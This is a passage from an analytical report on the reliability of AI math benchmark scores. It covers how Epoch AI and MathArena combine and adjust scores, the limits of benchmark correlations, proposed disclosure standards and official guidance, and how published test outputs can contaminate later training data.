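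Neither method corrects for selective reporting, because both assume that the missing scores would fit the same pattern as the published ones. MathArena avoids selective reporting by developers because it runs all the models itself. Epoch AI limits it by choosing its sources carefully. Of the 59 benchmarks listed in *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from other organizations' leaderboards, and relies on developers for only 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests on which the best current models no longer differ much, and GSM8K is the only math benchmark among them.

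### Best settings and known errors

When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different effort levels or providers, Epoch AI uses the highest to calculate the model's ECI. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, and it prevents a faulty provider from lowering the ECI.

However, the highest score is partly luck, as with the best of many checkpoints. If a model has four equally good settings and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average, while the score of a model tested at one setting wouldn't be inflated in this way. The highest scores on different benchmarks can also come from different settings, so a user may not be able to get all of them from one configuration. The index also doesn't show how much the best setting costs.

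Epoch AI also adjusts scores on benchmarks with known errors. It puts the error rate of the original FrontierMath at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4, and rescales scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. A score of 31% on the original Tier 4 becomes 31/0.6, or 52%. Without this correction, the faulty problems would count as extremely hard. If a model has also taken the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only that score.

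The rescaling assumes that a model would have solved the faulty problems, once corrected, at the same rate as the sound ones. It raises GPT-5.5's 35% on the old Tier 4 to 58%, well below the 72.5% that Digital Applied gives for the corrected version. Something other than the corrections may have contributed to that score, but the example shows how rough the adjustment can be. Because the rescaling multiplies every model's score on the tier by the same factor, it also can't correct an error that affected some models more than others, such as the grading fault that lowered only OpenAI's scores.

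### What a single number hides

GPT-6.1 Sol leads Opus 5.5 by 80.6% to 75.3% on MathArena overall, but Opus leads by 47.2% to 35.8% on ArXivLean's formal proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus's stronger coding may help. Opus's lead is six theorems out of 53 and could be chance, but it is the best available evidence for someone choosing a model to write Lean proofs, who would pick GPT-6.1 Sol if they went by the overall ranking.

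The overall ranking also depends on how much each benchmark counts, and no single weighting is right for every reader. MathArena weights every question equally, so ArXivLean, with 53 of the 373 current questions, counts for 14% of the total. If the three benchmarks counted equally, Sol's lead over Opus would shrink from 5.3 points to about 1.5. If ArXivLean counted for more than about 41%, Opus would lead.

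A general index can also hide weaknesses in math. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a math version of its index, which keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and recalculates each model's capability from its math scores alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well on math as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have tended to score lower on the math index than on the general one. The gap was less than 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so it may be closing.

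### Do correlations justify the rankings?

The best argument for combining scores that were measured differently is that models good at one benchmark are usually good at others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 within a category such as math or coding, and 0.68 between categories. If differences in set-up outweighed differences in ability, the correlations would be much lower.

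Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* similarly found that a single factor accounted for about half the variation in scores. A weaker second factor distinguished models, mostly Claude models, that were good at working with tools and software but worse at vision and advanced math. The analysis filled in missing scores from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

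These correlations support broad comparisons, such as between this year's best models and those of two years ago. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models separated by years differ on almost any task, which helps explain high correlations even on benchmarks where current models disagree, such as FrontierMath. Some pairs of benchmarks also share few models, with a minimum of five. With only five models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

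Even when scores on two benchmarks are highly correlated, a small lead on one is also weak evidence of a lead on the other. The table shows how often the model that leads on one benchmark would also lead on another, assuming scores on both are normally distributed across models with a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Lead on the first benchmark | Correlation of 0.73 | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
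| 2 points | 53% | 59% |
| 10 points | 65% | 86% |
| 20 points | 78% | 98% |

Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between ArXivMath and FrontierMath Tier 4, but even with a correlation that high, a 2-point lead on one benchmark predicts the leader on the other little better than a coin toss. On MathArena's overall ranking, GPT-6 Sol leads Opus 5.5 by 75.6% to 75.3%, and their rank intervals overlap. If a model had no ArXivLean score, a typical error in predicting that score would change its overall score by 0.8 points, more than twice the gap between these two models.

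## What should a published score come with?

A reader can allow for a majority vote or a low token limit only if the developer discloses it. To check how often scores come with such details, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature, token limit or prompt, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them.

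Some settings may appear in footnotes that nobody copied into the database, so these figures probably overstate how much developers leave out. But readers rarely have a second measurement to compare, since 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one organization. When multiple organizations had reported a score for the same pair, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a gap comes from an error or from different test conditions.

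### What the main proposals require

Hochlehnert and colleagues make six recommendations for testing reasoning models. Evaluators should use a shared software package on hardware that anyone can rent, average at least ten runs on small benchmarks, and tune the sampling settings for each model but keep them the same across benchmarks. They should also set a high token limit and use the right chat template, grade answers with a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and publish their code, prompts and outputs.

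Their survey of 21 open models shows how far developers were from this standard in early 2025. The developers used seven named harnesses, as well as custom code, to measure AIME 2024 scores. Only 12 of the scores were averages of ten or more attempts, and two of those used a temperature of zero, at which repeated attempts differ only through rounding.

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about RLVR. Researchers should give the trained model and its baseline the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against that number, and use at least three seeds. They should search the training data for test problems where possible, run completion tests, and include at least one benchmark that the model shows no sign of having memorized.

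The standard also covers how often a model declines to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left only 81, so some of R1's extra correct answers could come from guessing more. This matters less on AIME, where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, than on a test like First Proof's third round, which penalizes wrong solutions.

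Neither proposal requires developers to name a model's teachers or give its data cutoffs. Reuel and colleagues' cards include a description of the benchmark, a record of each run, and some facts about the model, such as its size and release date. The run records come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format with converters for several common harnesses. Each score also has a full label. For example, the label for "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" shows that the number is Artificial Analysis' accuracy figure for MATH-500.

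Thirty organizations contributed the results in the audit, which is the clearest sign of adoption for any of these proposals. One reason may be that software fills in the cards, whereas people had to fill in the earlier checklists, which saw little use. But the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the cards provide for.

Two other well-known standards have different targets. BetterBench (2024) is a set of 46 criteria for judging benchmarks. Its developers found that most of the 24 benchmarks they assessed did not report statistical significance or make results easy to replicate. STREAM is a checklist for the safety tests in developers' model reports, and its first version covers only chemistry and biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three leading developers' reports with STREAM, but it can't measure adoption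 because all three reports came out before the checklist.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026. The guide is voluntary and divides its practices into choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

In July, evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union built on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). It recommends grading every model's answers the same way, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find each model's best performance. An evaluator who adjusts these settings should record every change and its effect on the score. That record would help readers judge whether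 one model was tuned more than another.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gives a shorter list. It says evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The last item would have required Epoch AI to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath from the start. Such ties may be common, since Baack and colleagues found that among the benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025, 43.9% of authors were affiliated with industry.

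ISED also wants almost every score to have a confidence interval. In its example, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another 87, but their intervals overlap, so ISED warns that the second model may not be better. The warning is right because a lead of four questions could easily be chance, although overlap is a poor test of whether two scores differ. NIST has published statistical methods that separate accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar ones, and has tried them on 22 leading models. Anyone who publishes an interval should specify which of these two accuracies it describes.

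Official guidance is much weaker on training. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) contains draft templates that NIST plans to submit as the basis for an international standard. The basic model template requires only enough information to identify the model. The fields for training and evaluation are optional, so a developer could conform without publishing information about either.

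### A list of disclosures

The list below combines these proposals with the training details that they mostly leave out.

| Group | Disclosure | Comparison that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and pipeline | Exact version | The tested model with the one on sale, as with o3 |
| | Base model and any mid-training | Two training methods, if one had a better starting model |
| | Teachers | SFT with reinforcement learning, if only one had a teacher's help |
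| | Sources of SFT and RL data | Two methods or base models with unequal practice |
| | Number of training runs and how the developer chose one | Two methods, if one had a lucky run |
| | Data cutoff for every stage | Performance on seen and unseen contests |
| Exposure | Decontamination method | Two models that both "passed" filters of different strength |
| | Share of test questions matched | A benchmark score with ability on new problems |
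| | Access to the test, including for choosing checkpoints | A developer with access and one without |
| Run | Prompt, temperature, effort and token limit | Two models, if one ran under worse settings |
| | Attempts and counting rule | A single answer with a majority vote |
| | Tools and limits on their use | A model that can run code with one that can't |
| | Tokens and cost | Two models at the same budget |
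| | Harness and grader, with versions | Scores from different evaluators or dates |
| Result | Outcome of every attempt at every problem | Two models with close scores |
| | Uncertainty and what it covers | Scores a few points apart |
| | Scores on older and newer editions | Models with different exposure to the older one |

The outcomes for each problem are especially useful because readers can use them to calculate pass@k, estimate the uncertainty, run a paired test against another model, and rescore the model if a problem turns out to be faulty. For AIME with 64 attempts at each problem, the outcomes are a table of 1,920 ones and zeros. Checking a majority vote also requires the final answers, since the table doesn't show whether the wrong answers agreed.

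Complete disclosure makes problems with a comparison easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee that the comparison is sound. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) points out that researchers can fill in every field and still have used a contaminated training set or the wrong baseline.

### An open model and a closed one

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a fairly well-documented open model. Grok 3 was one of the leading closed models when xAI announced it in February 2025. The table compares what DeepSeek's paper and xAI's launch post disclosed. It also includes later measurements of DeepSeek's model by others.

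| Disclosure | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No details |
| Teachers | DeepSeek-R1 | Not given |
| SFT and RL data | 800,000 samples, described but not released in full; no RL | Large-scale RL; data not described |
| Data cutoff | January 2025 at the latest, when the weights came out | Not given |
| Decontamination | Ten-token filter on DeepSeek's own data | Not given |
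| Matches found | About six million math texts removed | Not given |
| Settings | Temperature 0.6, top_p 0.95, 32,768 tokens | "Highest level" of compute |
| Attempts | Average of 64 | Majority vote of 64 |
| Harness | Not named | Not named |
| Outcomes per problem | Outputs available from an outside rerun | Not given |
| Uncertainty | About 0.6 points from sampling, estimated from the rerun | Not given |
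| New contest | AIME 2025, from the rerun | AIME 2025, a week after the contest |

DeepSeek's disclosures let readers compare training methods because the base model is public. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested that model and measured 11.3% on AIME 2024 and 5.7% on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's model scored 17.4 and 16.6 points higher, with standard errors of about 2 points. AIME 2025 took place after the model's release and the gain was almost the same, so exposure to AIME 2024 can't explain most of it. Oat-Zero-1.5B, which other researchers trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, gained 4.7 and 1.0 points. These results are strong evidence that imitating R1 works well on this base model. They are weaker evidence about SFT in general because the teacher was strong and the token limit was higher.

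The AIME 2025 score also helps predict how the model will do on unseen contest problems. The model's 83.9% on MATH-500 is a worse guide, since the larger model in the same Qwen family can recite over half of that benchmark's problems when given only part of each. DeepSeek's count of removed texts doesn't help here, because its filter did not cover Qwen's pretraining data. Someone choosing a model can skip the published scores and test this model on their own problems.

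Grok 3's disclosures contain nothing useful about training methods. Its AIME 2025 score is better evidence of how the model performs on unseen mathematics, because xAI had only days to train on the problems before announcing the score. Without a data cutoff, though, readers can only infer from the dates that the problems were unseen, and the score is based on just 30 of them.

Grok 3 scored 93.3% with 64 answers per problem, but that figure doesn't show a buyer what producing those answers costs. The 77.3% for single attempts is more relevant to ordinary use. In either case, the buyer has to trust that the model on sale is the one xAI tested, because a provider can change a closed model without changing its name. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* concedes that outsiders can't solve this problem.

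### Trade secrets

Training data and methods help developers compete, so few developers will publish everything. Only 10 of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues cataloged were fully open-source. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend leaving proprietary information out of public documents, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has welcomed NIST's exceptions for such information.

This is a good reason to withhold datasets but not most of the list, because the number of attempts, the tools and the outcome on each problem reveal very little about how a developer built its model. Closed developers can also describe their filters in enough detail for others to test them, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5.

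ISED suggests different levels of disclosure of the data itself for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the model's developer. For math scores, an outside auditor could search the training data and publish only the number of test questions found. This would be much more reliable than looking for traces of contamination in the finished model, though the auditor would have to verify that the developer had handed over all the data.

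Government evaluators already test some models. NIST lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both models have public weights, so evaluators can run them without the developers' help. But independent testing supplies only the run and result parts of the list. Evaluators still need the developer's cooperation to learn about teachers, data sources and cutoffs.

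### Cost

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their standard makes evaluation more expensive. The international network stresses that outside evaluators often have small budgets and leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

Repeated runs add little cost on contest problems. MathArena's 2025 tests cost about six cents per answer, so ten attempts at each of the 30 problems in a year's AIME would cost around $19. Newer benchmarks are more expensive. Ten runs of MathArena's 373 current questions would cost about $4,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $43,000 for Gemini 4 Argon. But repeated runs are most useful on small tests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues used only three on the larger ones.

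Repeating the training is unrealistic for a frontier model, but a developer who trained only one can say so at no cost.

For most of the remaining items, evaluators only need to save what their software already records. Leaderboards could encourage this without waiting for developers to agree on a standard. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* suggests that leaderboards accept a file of settings with each score, check it, and list any missing fields next to the score, which would give developers a reason to fill them in.

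### Published outputs as training data

Releasing a model's outputs can contaminate later models, because a published solution contains the problem's content and often its answer. ISED adds that developers can generate new training examples from released test questions and concludes that evaluators must withhold a large share of a test to substantially reduce the risk.

Benchmark owners who keep their questions private can still publish the results for each problem. Epoch AI, for example, could list which of FrontierMath's numbered problems each model solved without revealing any questions. Readers could then run paired comparisons. They still couldn't check the answer key for errors, but an auditor with access to the questions could.

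Delaying the release is better for tests that evaluators replace regularly, because an expired edition's questions and outputs can be published without affecting the next one. MathArena accepts more risk by publishing outputs while a test is still in use, but publishing them early has helped users find faults in its set-up.

Evaluators who publish only part of a test can use the rest to check for contamination, as ISED recommends. As with FrontierMath's held-out problems, this check can detect only a large advantage on the published questions. Even if half of a 300-question test is secret, the difference between a model's scores on the two halves has a standard error of 4.6 points when the model solves about 80% of the questions.

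An outside body can also keep the whole test secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a program that grades models on exclusive data, which would prevent developers from training on the questions. The program doesn't yet cover mathematics. It is starting with image analysis, according to *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026).
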